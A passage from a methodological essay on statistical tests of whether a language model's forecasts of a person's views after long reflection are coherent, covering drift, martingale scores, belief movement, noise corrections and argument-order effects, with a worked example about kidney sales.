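Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many branches, so detecting a drift of 0.025 would take about 500. With only 40 branches, the smallest drift we have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is about 0.09.

This calculation treats the starting forecast of 0.60 as exact, but models often give a different figure when asked again, so a single answer isn't enough. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 0.10 and we ask only once, the standard error of the gap in the first example rises from 0.03 to about 0.10, and a gap of 0.12 is no longer convincing evidence of drift. If we ask the opening question as many times as we write branches, the number of branches needed to detect a drift of 0.05 rises from 125 to about 157.

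We can also repeat the question within each branch. If the standard deviation of 0.20 includes noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, asking five times per branch and averaging the answers reduces the number of branches needed from 125 to about 100. That takes 500 forecasts instead of 125, so it is worth doing only if writing the accounts takes most of the effort.

The bell curve is unreliable when a rare evening could change the forecast a great deal. Suppose the model thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of an evening that would cut the forecast from 0.60 to 0.10, and otherwise expects the forecast to rise to 0.61. These expectations are coherent, because the rare large fall balances the common small rises. But there is a 45 per cent chance that none of the 40 branches will include the rare evening. All 40 forecasts would then be 0.61, with no scatter, and the test would show a tiny drift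 with complete certainty. A highly significant gap of 0.01 is therefore worth distrusting.

### Splitting the forecast over one argument

A cheaper procedure looks at a single argument and needs only four forecasts. Take the argument that society already lets people do dangerous work for pay. We ask the model for the chance that Ana would find this argument sound, and it answers 0.4. It gives a depth 3 forecast of 0.80 supposing that she does and 0.40 supposing that she does not. The overall forecast that these answers imply is

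0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.56,

which is 0.04 below the 0.60 that the model gave directly.

Suppose the two conditional forecasts had been 0.80 and 0.70. Then they could not average to 0.60, whatever the probability that she finds the argument sound, because a weighted average of 0.80 and 0.70 lies between them. The model's forecast of a yes would rise whether or not she accepted the argument. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches, described this kind of reasoning in 1631. Courts took an accused woman's fear in prison as proof of guilt, and they took calm as proof too, since witches were supposed to put on a bold front. A judge who reasons like this should have been more confident of her guilt before seeing how she behaved.

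*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* includes this procedure, called ExpEvidence, among its ten tests. It also describes two precautions that apply to Ana. The first is to ask for each forecast separately, since a model that sees all four questions together could do the sum and adjust its last answer. The second is to pair only related questions. The paper's pipeline had a language model rate 2,000 possible pairs for relevance and kept the best 200, to avoid questions such as what SpaceX will be worth given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A model has rarely seen anyone reason about such a pair, so its answers might be weak evidence of how it handles sensible ones.

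The best arguments to test are those where the model's forecast for Ana depends heavily on whether she accepts them. If it gives 0.60 whether or not she accepts an argument, the forecasts agree whatever chance it gives to her accepting it, so we learn little from the test. The question for the other half of the split should cover every case in which she does not find the argument sound, including those in which she never makes up her mind.

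The gap of 0.04 could be noise. If each of the four answers has a standard deviation of 0.10 when repeated, the gap between the direct and the implied forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.13. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.04 therefore takes about 80 repetitions of each question. The impossible pair, 0.80 and 0.70, needs only about 16 repetitions of each to show that the lower forecast really is above 0.60.

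### Conservation of expected evidence

Both procedures rest on conservation of expected evidence, the theorem that the average of the possible later probabilities, weighted by their chances, equals the present one. The equation for Y, the event that Ana says yes at depth 3, was an instance of it. With E standing for her finding the argument sound, instead of her warming to the idea, that equation becomes

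P(Y) = P(Y | E) × P(E) + P(Y | not E) × P(not E).

P(E) and P(not E) add up to 1, so we can subtract P(Y) from both sides to get an equation about changes:

[P(Y | E) − P(Y)] × P(E) + [P(Y | not E) − P(Y)] × P(not E) = 0.

In the example, the forecast rises by 0.20 with chance 0.4, which contributes +0.08, and falls by 0.20 with chance 0.6, which contributes −0.12. The total is −0.04 when it should be zero. The model could bring the total to zero by changing any one of its four answers. For example, it could raise the chance that she finds the argument sound to 0.5, or raise the forecast for the case in which she doesn't to about 0.47.

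The same balance holds for any number of possible evenings, as long as exactly one of them happens, so we can average over branches. The weights come from sampling in the first procedure and from the model's stated probabilities in the second.

Yudkowsky named the theorem in August 2007. *[SEQ RERUN] Conservation of Expected Evidence* summarises his version as the claim that, on average, you must expect to end up "exactly as confident as when you started out". So you can look for evidence to test a theory, but you can't expect any evidence to confirm it.

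The theorem allows a forecast to rise more often than it falls, or the reverse. According to LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a small chance of strong evidence one way has to balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. Suppose 36 of the 40 branches raise Ana's forecast from 0.60 to 0.65 and the other four cut it to 0.15. The mean is still 0.60, so there is no drift. Someone who reads only a few branches, or counts how many went up, will often wrongly conclude that the forecast drifts.

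### A regression on the starting forecast

The model might also raise some people's forecasts and lower others', so that the average change is zero. This would happen if simulated reflection always made people more settled in their present views. A test of the average change alone would miss these shifts.

A sequence whose expected next value always equals the present one is a martingale, and a coherent forecaster's successive forecasts of the same event form one. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test that uses many questions at once. They had language models reason about future events, contested opinions and decisions on conference papers. A second model read the reasoning and scored the belief that it expressed at each stage, from 0 to 1. They then fitted a straight line to the changes:

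change = slope × starting belief + constant + error.

If the martingale property holds, the expected change is zero at every starting belief, so the slope should be zero. He et al. call the slope the Martingale Score. When it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, relative to the average change. They call this pattern belief entrenchment, and most of the slopes they measured were positive. A negative slope means that beliefs tend to move back toward the middle, which suggests over-reaction to each new consideration.

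To apply this to reflection, we take a few hundred people and claims, get a depth 3 forecast for each, write one branch to depth 1 and ask for the forecast again. Suppose the fitted slope is 0.10 and the constant is −0.05. Then, on average, forecasts that started at 0.80 rose by 0.03, those that started at 0.20 fell by 0.03, and those that started at 0.50 did not move. A group with an average starting forecast of 0.50 would therefore show no overall drift.

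The slope doesn't detect a shift that is the same for every forecast. A model that adds 0.12 to every forecast has a slope of zero and a constant of 0.12, so its Martingale Score would be perfect. We should therefore report the average change along with the slope. We should also group the forecasts by claim when computing standard errors, because two hundred forecasts about five claims are not two hundred independent observations. An argument that moves the model's forecast for Ana will probably move its forecasts for everyone else asked about kidneys.

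He and colleagues considered scoring models by the share of variation in belief changes that the starting belief explains, but chose the slope of the change against the starting belief instead. The share also depends on how much beliefs change for other reasons, so two models with the same slope could get different scores because one read more surprising material.

### Movement and uncertainty

Suppose the model continues one branch past the first evening, through six months of study and then to the end of the year, giving the depth 3 forecast at each point. Its forecasts are 0.60 at the start, 0.80 after the evening, 0.60 after six months and 0.90 after a year. Each change may have had a good reason, but a forecaster that keeps making changes this large should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

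Augenblick and Rabin (2019) formalize this idea in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.50 and is zero when p is 0 or 1. A coherent forecaster's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence comes in.

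| Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.24 to 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 to 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.16 to 0.24 | −0.08 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.24 to 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.24 to 0.09 | 0.15 |

The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step from p to q, squared movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1) × (p − q).

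We know p before the step, and by conservation of expected evidence, the expected value of q is p. The right-hand side therefore has an expected value of zero at each step, and so does its sum over any number of steps.

Ana's path has 0.02 more movement than uncertainty reduction, but a gap like this on a single path can't show incoherence. Suppose a coherent forecaster at 0.60 is equally likely to move to 0.80 or 0.40. The movement is 0.04 either way. Uncertainty falls by 0.08 in the first case and does not change in the second, since 0.40 is as uncertain as 0.60. Movement and reduction differ by 0.04 on each path and are equal only on average.

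A single path can be suspicious only when it is extreme. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a path ends in certainty, its expected total movement equals the uncertainty at the start, which is 0.24 for Ana. Their bound implies that a coherent forecaster starting from 0.60 would exceed a total of 2.6 at most one time in twenty. Passing that limit would take about thirty swings of 0.30. They found no similar way to reject a single path for moving too little. If each month of study has a slight chance of turning up a fact that would settle the matter against kidney sales, the forecast can rise slightly every month that no such fact appears, without any error.

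To run the test, we write many paths, compute movement minus reduction for each step, and check whether the average differs from zero by more than about two standard errors. Augenblick and Rabin advise using the test only when the total movement across all the paths is at least 3, which would take about 18 paths like the one in the table. This rule came from simulations and protects against the rare-evening problem, in which a sample contains only tiny changes in one direction.

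They also report average movement divided by average reduction in uncertainty, which should be 1. The ratio was 1.20 among 3,408 volunteers who forecast political events, so their forecasts moved 20 per cent more than their gains in certainty could justify. It was 0.93 for a baseball website's running estimates of who would win and 1.05 for prices on a large betting exchange. If a language model had a ratio of 1.2, its forecasts would show about as much excess movement as the volunteers' did.

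### What each statistic detects

All these tests multiply the next change in the forecast by a quantity we knew beforehand, then check whether the product averages zero, as it should if the forecaster is coherent. The choice of quantity determines which kind of drift the test detects best.

| Multiply each change by | Drift that it detects best |
|---|---|
| 1 | the same direction for everyone |
| starting forecast minus the average starting forecast | high and low forecasts moving apart or together |
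| 1 − 2 × starting forecast | toward or away from 0.50 |
| the model's own credence in the claim minus the starting forecast | toward the model's own opinion |

The first three rows are the average over branches, the regression, and the comparison of movement with uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin mention the fourth as a way to detect motivated beliefs, which requires knowing which belief the motive favours. For forecasts of reflection, the obvious candidate is the model's own view, because a model may assume that anyone who thinks for long enough will come to agree with it. If the model's credence that kidney sales should be allowed is 0.90, we can check whether its forecasts for people who start at 0.20 and at 0.60 both tend to rise as reflection proceeds.

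No single test is best at detecting every fault, as Augenblick and Rabin showed by simulating forecasters with known faults. When the forecaster gave too much weight to each new piece of evidence, their movement test detected the fault in 62 per cent of samples of 100 paths, and a test on the average change detected it in 3 per cent. When the forecaster weighed evidence correctly but started from 0.60 instead of the correct 0.50, the movement test detected the error in 6 per cent of samples, and the average-change test in 52 per cent.

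Ana's drift is of the latter kind. Her forecast starts at 0.60, so an average rise of 0.12 changes the movement statistic by only (1 − 1.2) × 0.12, or −0.024. If she had started at exactly 0.50, the change would have been zero however large the drift, so the movement test cannot detect any fault in a step that starts there. The average over branches is therefore the better first check for whether simulated reflection pushes people toward one particular answer, and the movement test is useful for finding over-reaction.

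### Noise that looks like over-reaction

A model often gives different answers to the same question because it picks its words partly at random. Having a second model score the text adds more noise. In He and colleagues' study, the judge model's scores correlated at 0.88 with one human rater's and 0.72 with another's. This noise does not bias the average over branches as long as the errors cancel out, but it does bias the other two statistics and makes a coherent forecaster seem to over-react.

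Suppose the model's true forecast for each person never changes, but its answers vary around that forecast. If the true forecast for Ana is 0.60 and the model's first answer is 0.70, its next answer will probably be lower, so we record a high starting forecast followed by a fall. When the first answer is too low, we tend to record a low starting forecast followed by a rise. Across a few hundred people, this produces a negative slope between starting forecast and later change, even though no true forecast changed.

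Akke and colleagues work out the size of this false slope. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the true starting forecasts have variance V, the expected slope for a coherent forecaster is

−σ² / (V + σ²).

The numerator is there because the same error raises the starting forecast and lowers the measured change. The denominator is the observed variance of the starting forecasts, including noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the true forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, the slope is −0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2. The forecasts of a forecaster with no drift would therefore appear to move a fifth of the way toward the average forecast.

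Noise also adds 2σ² to the movement in each step, because the errors in the earlier and later answers both contribute. With σ = 0.1, this adds 0.02 per step, or 0.06 over the three steps of Ana's path, which is three times the excess we calculated for it.

The simplest remedy is to ask each question several times and average the answers. Averaging k answers divides the variance of the noise by k. With five answers, the false slope shrinks from −0.2 to about −0.05, and with 25 to about −0.01. Each repetition needs a fresh conversation, and it's better to vary the wording too, because if one phrasing always leads the model to answer too high, repeating it won't remove that bias.

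An easier remedy is to ask for the starting forecast twice, put the first answer on the horizontal axis of the regression, and measure the change from the second. The error in the first answer then has no effect on the measured change, so a coherent forecaster has an expected slope of zero. Any real slope comes out too small, in this example by a fifth.

Akke and colleagues used a method for beliefs measured at three or more points in time. It relates the latest change to the belief one step further back, whose error plays no part in that change:

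slope = Cov(b₃ − b₂, b₁) / Cov(b₂, b₁),

where b₁, b₂ and b₃ are successive measured beliefs and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. For the movement test, they estimate the noise from pairs of successive changes and subtract it. An answer that is too high by chance makes the change before it too large and the change after it too small, so noise tends to produce successive changes in opposite directions.

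They checked both corrections on a simulated reasoner that updated perfectly but reported its beliefs with noise. The uncorrected slope was −0.035, close to the −0.040 that the formula predicted, and the corrected slope was 0.002. Correction reduced excess movement from 0.024 per step to about −0.001. Both corrections assume that errors at different times are unrelated. A judge that consistently overrates confident prose would break that assumption if the model's prose stayed confident from one step to the next.

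Even after the corrections, the five language models that Akke and colleagues studied over-reacted to experimental results. The mostly positive slopes that He and colleagues found were uncorrected, but noise of this kind can't explain them, since it pushes slopes downward. If anything, the entrenchment was stronger than their figures suggest. The two studies are compatible, because He and colleagues' models mostly reasoned without new data, while Akke and colleagues gave theirs new results at every step. Simulated reflection could resemble either, depending on how much new material Ana meets in the branches.

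Rounding is a smaller problem. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding to the nearest 0.05 changed the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction only slightly, in either direction, while rounding to the nearest 0.10 raised it to 1.09 in the one case they report. Models tend to give round numbers, so it is sensible to ask for two decimal places, although the second may not mean much.

Whether to correct for noise depends on how we will use the forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin point out that if someone's real beliefs fluctuate at random, the fluctuations are a failure of rationality and a test should detect them. Correcting for noise makes sense when we want to know whether the model drifts, or when we plan to average many answers before using them. But for someone who will ask about Ana only once, a forecast that could as easily have been 0.50 or 0.70 is unreliable even if the model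 doesn't drift.

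## Testing agreement between forecasts at different depths

In the drift tests, the tester repeatedly asks how likely Ana is to say yes after decades of reflection. A tester can also ask for separate forecasts of whether she would say yes after the evening, after a year and after decades, and check whether those forecasts are consistent with each other.

On their own, these forecasts barely constrain one another. A model can give 0.35 for the evening, 0.90 for the year and 0.10 for the decades without breaking any law of probability, because people change their minds and change them back. The forecasts constrain one another more once the model also forecasts how likely Ana's answer is to differ between two depths. Suppose it gives 0.475 for the year, 0.60 for the decades, and a 0.10 chance that those two answers would differ. The probability of a yes can't shift by more than the probability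 that the answer changes, so the two forecasts can be at most 0.10 apart. They are 0.125 apart, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

### Building the long forecast out of short steps

A fuller test combines five smaller forecasts into a depth 3 forecast and compares the result with the model's direct answer of 0.60. "No" here means any answer other than yes. Each question again goes into a fresh conversation.

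| Question about Ana | Model's answer | Effect on the result of adding 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes after the evening? | 0.35 | +0.030 |
| If yes after the evening, yes after a year? | 0.80 | +0.021 |
| If no after the evening, yes after a year? | 0.30 | +0.039 |
| If yes after a year, yes after decades? | 0.90 | +0.048 |
| If no after a year, yes after decades? | 0.30 | +0.053 |

By the law of iterated expectations, the chance of a yes after a year is 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.65 × 0.30 = 0.475. Applying the law again gives the chance of a yes after decades, 0.475 × 0.90 + 0.525 × 0.30 = 0.585. This composed forecast is 0.015 below the direct one, so for practical purposes the two agree. If repeated answers to each question have a standard deviation of 0.10, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.13, and telling a gap of 0.015 from zero would take about 620 repetitions of every question.

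The agreement is fragile, though. If the model had answered 0.20 instead of 0.30 in both places, the result would have been 0.487, a tenth lower, and Ana would have been more likely to end at no than at yes. Few of us could say whether someone who rejects kidney sales after a year of study has a 0.20 or a 0.30 chance of later changing their mind, and a model's answer may depend on the wording of the question.

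The last column of the table shows that errors in the final step matter most. An error about the evening matters less because Ana has decades to change her mind afterwards. By these figures, the chance of a yes after decades is 0.78 if she says yes tonight and 0.48 if she says no. The model's direct forecast is therefore consistent with its four later answers only if it falls between those two numbers. A direct forecast of 0.45 would have contradicted them whatever Ana says tonight.

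If the five answers err independently with a standard deviation of 0.10, the errors partly cancel, and the composed forecast's error has a standard deviation of about 0.09. But if the model slightly overestimates people's readiness to say yes, and all five answers are 0.05 too high, the composed forecast is 0.095 too high, even though the error is too small to notice in any one answer.

Cutting the decades into single years can make the problem worse. Suppose the model gives Ana a 0.05 chance of changing her answer in any one year, in either direction. After thirty years, her chance of ending at yes would differ by only 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, depending on whether she started at yes or no. Her first answer would be almost useless for predicting her last, which is implausible for most people. The mistake is to treat someone who has held a view for twenty years as just as likely to drop it as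 someone who took it up last month.

### Why the last answer is not enough

The two-step sum is exact only if the 0.90 is an average over every way Ana could have arrived at yes after a year. She might have said yes on the first evening and never wavered, or come round during the year. A model asked to assume only that Ana says yes after a year may base its forecast on one typical history, so it is safer to give it each history separately.

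| After the evening, then after a year | Chance of this history | Chance of a yes after decades |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.280 | 0.95 |
| no, yes | 0.195 | 0.80 |
| yes, no | 0.070 | 0.60 |
| no, no | 0.455 | 0.25 |

Weighting the last column by the middle one gives 0.578. The average chance of a later yes is 0.89 among the versions of Ana who say yes after a year and 0.30 among those who say no, so the short questions did not distort the result here. They can distort it a lot when the tester takes the final step from simulated branches, which may include too many changes of mind. If Ana switched during the year in those branches, the final step would be 0.80 after a yes and 0.60 after a no, and the composed forecast would be 0.695.

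Using only the last answer can also make a coherent model look incoherent. Suppose a tester asks for the chance of a yes after decades, given a yes tonight. The correct figure, calculated from the full histories, is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88, but chaining forecasts that use only the last answer gives 0.78. A tester who relied on the chained figure would wrongly reject a model's correct reply of 0.88.

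Even a full list of yes and no answers omits information, such as how confident Ana is. She would say yes with a credence of either 0.51 or 0.99, but she would not be equally likely to keep saying it. So the model should be given the whole simulated account at each step, as in the drift test, with the branches continued through the year. Writing out the decades as well and counting the yeses is a poor use of effort, because with 40 branches the fraction of yeses has a standard error of about 0.08, compared with about 0.03 for the average forecast in the drift test's example.

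### Forecasts that rise with depth

The composed forecasts start at zero, since Ana would say no today, and rise to 0.35, 0.475 and 0.585. This rise differs from the drift in the previous tests because a yes tonight and a yes after decades are different events. Using the histories above, the forecast for depth 3 goes to 0.88 if she says yes tonight and to about 0.415 if she says no. Weighted by the probability of each answer, these average to the original 0.578.

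In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) proved the same result for models that work through mathematics problems. In their terms, a model's verdict is the chance that its final answer will be correct, and its commitment is the chance that its answer would be correct if it were stopped now. The verdict is a martingale, but the commitment may rise or fall predictably. The verdict minus the commitment equals the expected remaining change in the commitment. The proof doesn't depend on the answers being about mathematics, so "correct" can be replaced by "yes". After an evening that ends in a yes, Ana's commitment is 1 and her verdict is 0.88, so her commitment is expected to fall by 0.12 over the years to come.

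An influence can change an immediate answer much more than the answer reached after further reasoning. Zhou and colleagues inserted a wrong answer into a small model's reasoning at 90 points where it already had the right one. The model was right 32 per cent of the time when made to answer at once, but 94 per cent of the time when allowed to go on reasoning, nearly as often as without the interference. Similarly, an eloquent article at the end of Ana's evening could change tonight's answer but hardly affect a coherent forecast for depth 3.

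Their study also shows that comparing average accuracy across depths can mislead, because the mix of problems changes. Accuracy among the chains of reasoning still running fell as the chains grew longer, because easy problems finished early and left the hard ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the chains that continued improved by 20 points over the later stages, while the loss of finished chains lowered the average by 24.

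Branches about Ana can produce the same illusion. Suppose she says yes after the evening in 14 of 40 branches, and the model ends 10 of those early because she has made up her mind. Only 4 of the 30 remaining branches contain a yes, so the share falls from 35 to 13 per cent even though Ana hasn't changed her answer in any branch. Carrying the finished branches forward with their last answers corrects this.

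If only the forecaster must be coherent, the model may expect Ana's credence to average 0.30 today, 0.38 after the evening, 0.46 after a year and 0.55 after decades. If Ana must be coherent as well, all four averages must be 0.30, apart from changes she could not have foreseen.

Forecasts of the intermediate steps can show that Ana's credence drifts even when the final forecast does not. Ana starts with a credence of 0.30 and says yes only above 0.50, so without drift her chance of a later yes must be below 0.60, and the final forecast of 0.585 just passes. The model also gives her a 0.475 chance of saying yes after a year and, if she says no then, a 0.30 chance of a later yes. If she says yes after a year, her credence is above 0.50. If she says no, her expected later credence is above 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, so without drift her credence after the year must also average above 0.15. Her overall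 average after a year would then be above 0.475 × 0.50 + 0.525 × 0.15 = 0.316, which is more than the 0.30 she started with, so the step forecasts imply drift.

### Checks that no theorem backs

Some other comparisons between depths are useful even though the laws of probability don't require a particular result. A bad result can show that a forecast rests on unreliable steps, but it doesn't prove the model incoherent.

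One test is whether Ana at depth 3 still accepts the reasons for which she changed her mind earlier. Suppose a branch has her say yes after the evening because society already pays people to do dangerous work. Decades later she still says yes, but now thinks that argument was confused. Her answers agree, but the first change does not support her later view. In an example from Yudkowsky, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, when his real reason is that he hates Steve. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of what Fred "wants".

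A good forecast can fail this check, because people often reach a sound view by a bad argument and find the good one later. The check can also be too easy to pass, because the same model writes both the early and the late Ana and may have the late one approve of whatever came before. To detect this, the tester should insert a reason that Ana never held and see whether the late Ana claims it persuaded her.

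We can also check whether the model is consistent about which version of a person is wiser. For example, we could describe three versions of Ana, one who spent her year on the economics of transplants, one who worked on a dialysis ward, and one who read moral philosophy, and ask the model which of each pair is better placed to judge kidney sales. If it ranks the economist above the nurse, the nurse above the philosopher, and the philosopher above the economist, its rankings don't identify a wisest Ana, and it becomes unclear whose answer "after full reflection" refers to.

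A sensible rule can produce circles like this. Suppose wisdom here means knowledge of the facts, sympathy and skill in argument, and the wiser of two people is the one who is ahead on two of the three. The economist is best on facts, followed by the nurse and then the philosopher. On sympathy the order is nurse, philosopher, economist, and on argument it is philosopher, economist, nurse. The rule then gives the circle above. Noise can also produce circles. A model that answered all three questions by tossing a coin would produce a circle one time in four, so each comparison needs repeating until there is a clear majority.

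The last check reverses the order of two kinds of improvement that Yudkowsky treated as separate, knowing more and thinking longer. Fred needs a fact to choose the box with the diamond, but someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks may only need another week of thought to see that three ropes and a teddy bear would do. We can forecast Ana's answer if she learns all the relevant facts and then thinks for years, and again if she thinks for years and then learns the facts. Suppose the forecast probabilities of a yes are 0.64 and 0.50, respectively. They might differ because Ana may build her principles around the deaths on the waiting list if she learns about them first, but interpret the same figures in light of a principle about exploitation if she has already settled on one.

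Since these are forecasts of two different lives, they may differ without contradiction. But then the definition of depth 3 as "decades with full information" covers two questions with different answers. (The order of single arguments within an evening needs a separate test.) Before drawing that conclusion, we should give both Anas more time, because the one who learned the facts last has had no chance to think about them. If the gap of 0.14 shrinks to 0.04 after another round of learning and thinking, the order hardly matters in the long run. If it persists, a forecast for depth 3 has to specify the order. Yudkowsky left a broader version of this question open. He thought that different reasonable ways of defining the extrapolation might lead to different self-consistent results, or all to essentially the same one.

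### What happens when models themselves think for longer

Several experiments have tested whether language models express the same values in short answers as in long ones, or after a little thinking as after a lot. None asked a model to forecast a person's view, so they can't show whether forecasts about Ana agree across depths. They are still relevant because a model may base its forecast for Ana partly on what it would conclude itself.

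Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers from five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In the long ones, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with the most important first. Nair and Wang then ranked 301 values by how strongly each kind of answer favoured them. The short-answer and long-answer rankings correlated only weakly. Rankings from 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with rankings from 5. Some of the mismatch must come from comparing two different tasks, choosing an action and ordering a list.

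Turning on a model's thinking mode seems to change fewer verdicts. Madur (2026, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, three times with thinking on and three times with it off or at its lowest setting. The majority verdict flipped in 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5. The ethical framework the model named as its reason changed more often, in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios. Both sets of figures include ordinary variation, because verdicts also differed among three identical runs in up to 7 scenarios and frameworks in up to 22. Madur wrote the scenarios himself, and many are famous cases that were probably in the models' training data.

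*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) followed 3,596 pieces of moral reasoning by GPT-5 and two open models over four steps. The dominant framework changed at 55 to 58 per cent of the transitions between steps, and only 16 to 18 per cent of the pieces kept one framework throughout. This fits with the idea that reasons change more than verdicts. If simulated people reason like this, the check on whether a later Ana accepts her earlier reasons will often fail, even when her answer is stable.

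Longer reasoning does not consistently shift models' answers in one direction. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play a game in which four players can keep their money or put it into a pot that is doubled and shared equally. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered in a single step, and in 33 per cent when it reasoned in fifteen. But it also wrote the list of steps, and one list ended with an instruction to ensure its self-interest, so part of the effect may be due to the steps themselves. The shift went the other way in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), where a model's rate of aligned answers on test items about self-interest rose from 84 per cent with no reasoning to 97 per cent with up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning.

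Longer thinking also doesn't reliably bring a model's answers closer to the values it states. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which of ten values should guide advice in 500 scenarios, then had them write the advice either at once or after four steps of reasoning. They scored the match between stated values and advice from 0 to 1, where random labels would score about 0.3. With reasoning, the score fell from 0.45 to 0.42 for GPT-4o, from 0.48 to 0.43 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.44 to 0.40 for Qwen3 8B, but rose from 0.48 to 0.50 for Gemini 3 Flash.

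What a model thinks about may matter more than how long it thinks. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), thinking about the moral stakes before acting moved two models' choices closer to their own moral judgement than a non-moral task of the same length did. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied choices such as whether to rescue an e-book reader from five centimetres of water before leading a healthy dog out of it. Adding a rule like "people or animals before property" to the reasoning made four models choose the person or animal 19 to 38 percentage points more often, while reminders of the facts shifted choices by 0.7 to 5.2 points. One such sentence could also change the result of a simulated year for Ana, so a tester should read the branches as well as average them.

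Asking a model to think more also does not guarantee that it will. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models on 30 decisions designed to bring out six human biases, with thinking limits of up to 8,192 tokens. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 tokens on average whether the limit was 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192. Bias did not reliably fall in any model as it used more thinking tokens. Similarly, a model told to write a year of Ana's reflection and a model told to write decades of it may produce accounts of the same length with the same arguments. Agreement between those forecasts would mean very little. We should count how many new considerations each account contains before comparing them, and keep the model's own thinking allowance the same at every depth, so that a difference between the forecasts reflects Ana's extra reflection and not the model's.

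## Testing whether the order of arguments changes the forecast

A tester can reorder a prompt about Ana in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is to change the listing order, which is the order in which the prompt gives the facts about her. This changes nothing about Ana, so the forecast should stay the same. A forecaster that gives 0.60 for one listing and 0.50 for another has given one event two probabilities on the same information, and at least one of them is wrong. The second is to change the hearing order, which is the order in which Ana hears the arguments during the evening the prompt describes. The forecast may reasonably change in this case, because people do sometimes reach a different view when they hear things in a different order.

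### Shuffling the description

To test whether listing order affects the forecast, we write the description of Ana as a dozen separate facts, such as her age, her job and her views on organ donation, and put them in 20 random orders. We ask for the depth 3 forecast five times with each order and average the five answers. If repeated answers to an identical prompt have a standard deviation of 0.10, these averages will have a standard deviation of 0.10/√5, or about 0.045, even if order has no effect. If their standard deviation is instead 0.06, the listing order contributes √(0.06² − 0.045²), or about 0.04, because variances add. Averaging over many orders would reduce this error, but repeating the same order would not.

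People usually mention important things first, so a coherent forecaster might give more weight to the first fact in a list. Telling the model that the list is in random order removes this reason for favoring the first fact. Facts that describe a sequence, such as an illness that followed a change of job, need dates so that shuffling them doesn't change their meaning.

Simulations of survey respondents often skip this test. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), each simulated consumer had 31 attributes from a real person's survey answers, always in the same order, with 21 personal values at the end, just before the question. The paper lists this as a limitation. If the model gives extra weight to what it read last, values will seem to influence consumers more than they do.

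The order of the tester's own questions can also matter. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and a Claude model gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether they judged how well the evidence fitted each hypothesis before or after giving their prior and final probabilities. This is another reason to ask each question in a fresh conversation.

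### Three arguments in six orders

To test hearing order, we change only the order in which Ana hears three arguments. The two for sales are that society already lets people do dangerous work for pay and that patients die on the waiting list. The one against is that only the poor would sell. We write an account of the evening for each of the six orders, keeping the wording of the arguments identical, and ask for the depth 3 forecast after each.

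| Order in which Ana hears the arguments | Forecast |
|---|---|
| dangerous work, waiting list, the poor | 0.66 |
| dangerous work, the poor, waiting list | 0.64 |
| waiting list, dangerous work, the poor | 0.58 |
| waiting list, the poor, dangerous work | 0.60 |
| the poor, dangerous work, waiting list | 0.48 |
| the poor, waiting list, dangerous work | 0.52 |

The forecast averages 0.65 when the argument about dangerous work comes first, 0.59 when the one about the waiting list does and 0.50 when the one about the poor does. These are 0.07 above, 0.01 above and 0.08 below the overall average of 0.58. Each pair of forecasts with the same first argument differs by at most 0.04. The choice of first argument accounts for 95 per cent of the sum of squared differences from the overall average (0.0228 of 0.0240).

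How strongly these figures support a real effect depends on how many answers each one averages. If each is a single answer with a standard deviation of 0.10, noise alone would spread six answers over a range of about 0.25 on average, and these span only 0.18. The grouping by leading argument is slightly stronger evidence, but six unrelated numbers would pair up with their nearest neighbours this way one time in fifteen. If each figure is instead the average of 25 answers, which takes 150 forecasts in all, its standard error is 0.02. The difference between two leading arguments, each averaged over two orders, then also has a standard error of 0.02, and the gap of 0.15 between leading with dangerous work and leading with the poor is more than seven times that.

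We should look at all the positions, and not only at the one that comes first.

| Argument | Average when first | When in the middle | When last |
|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous work | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| waiting list | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| the poor | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

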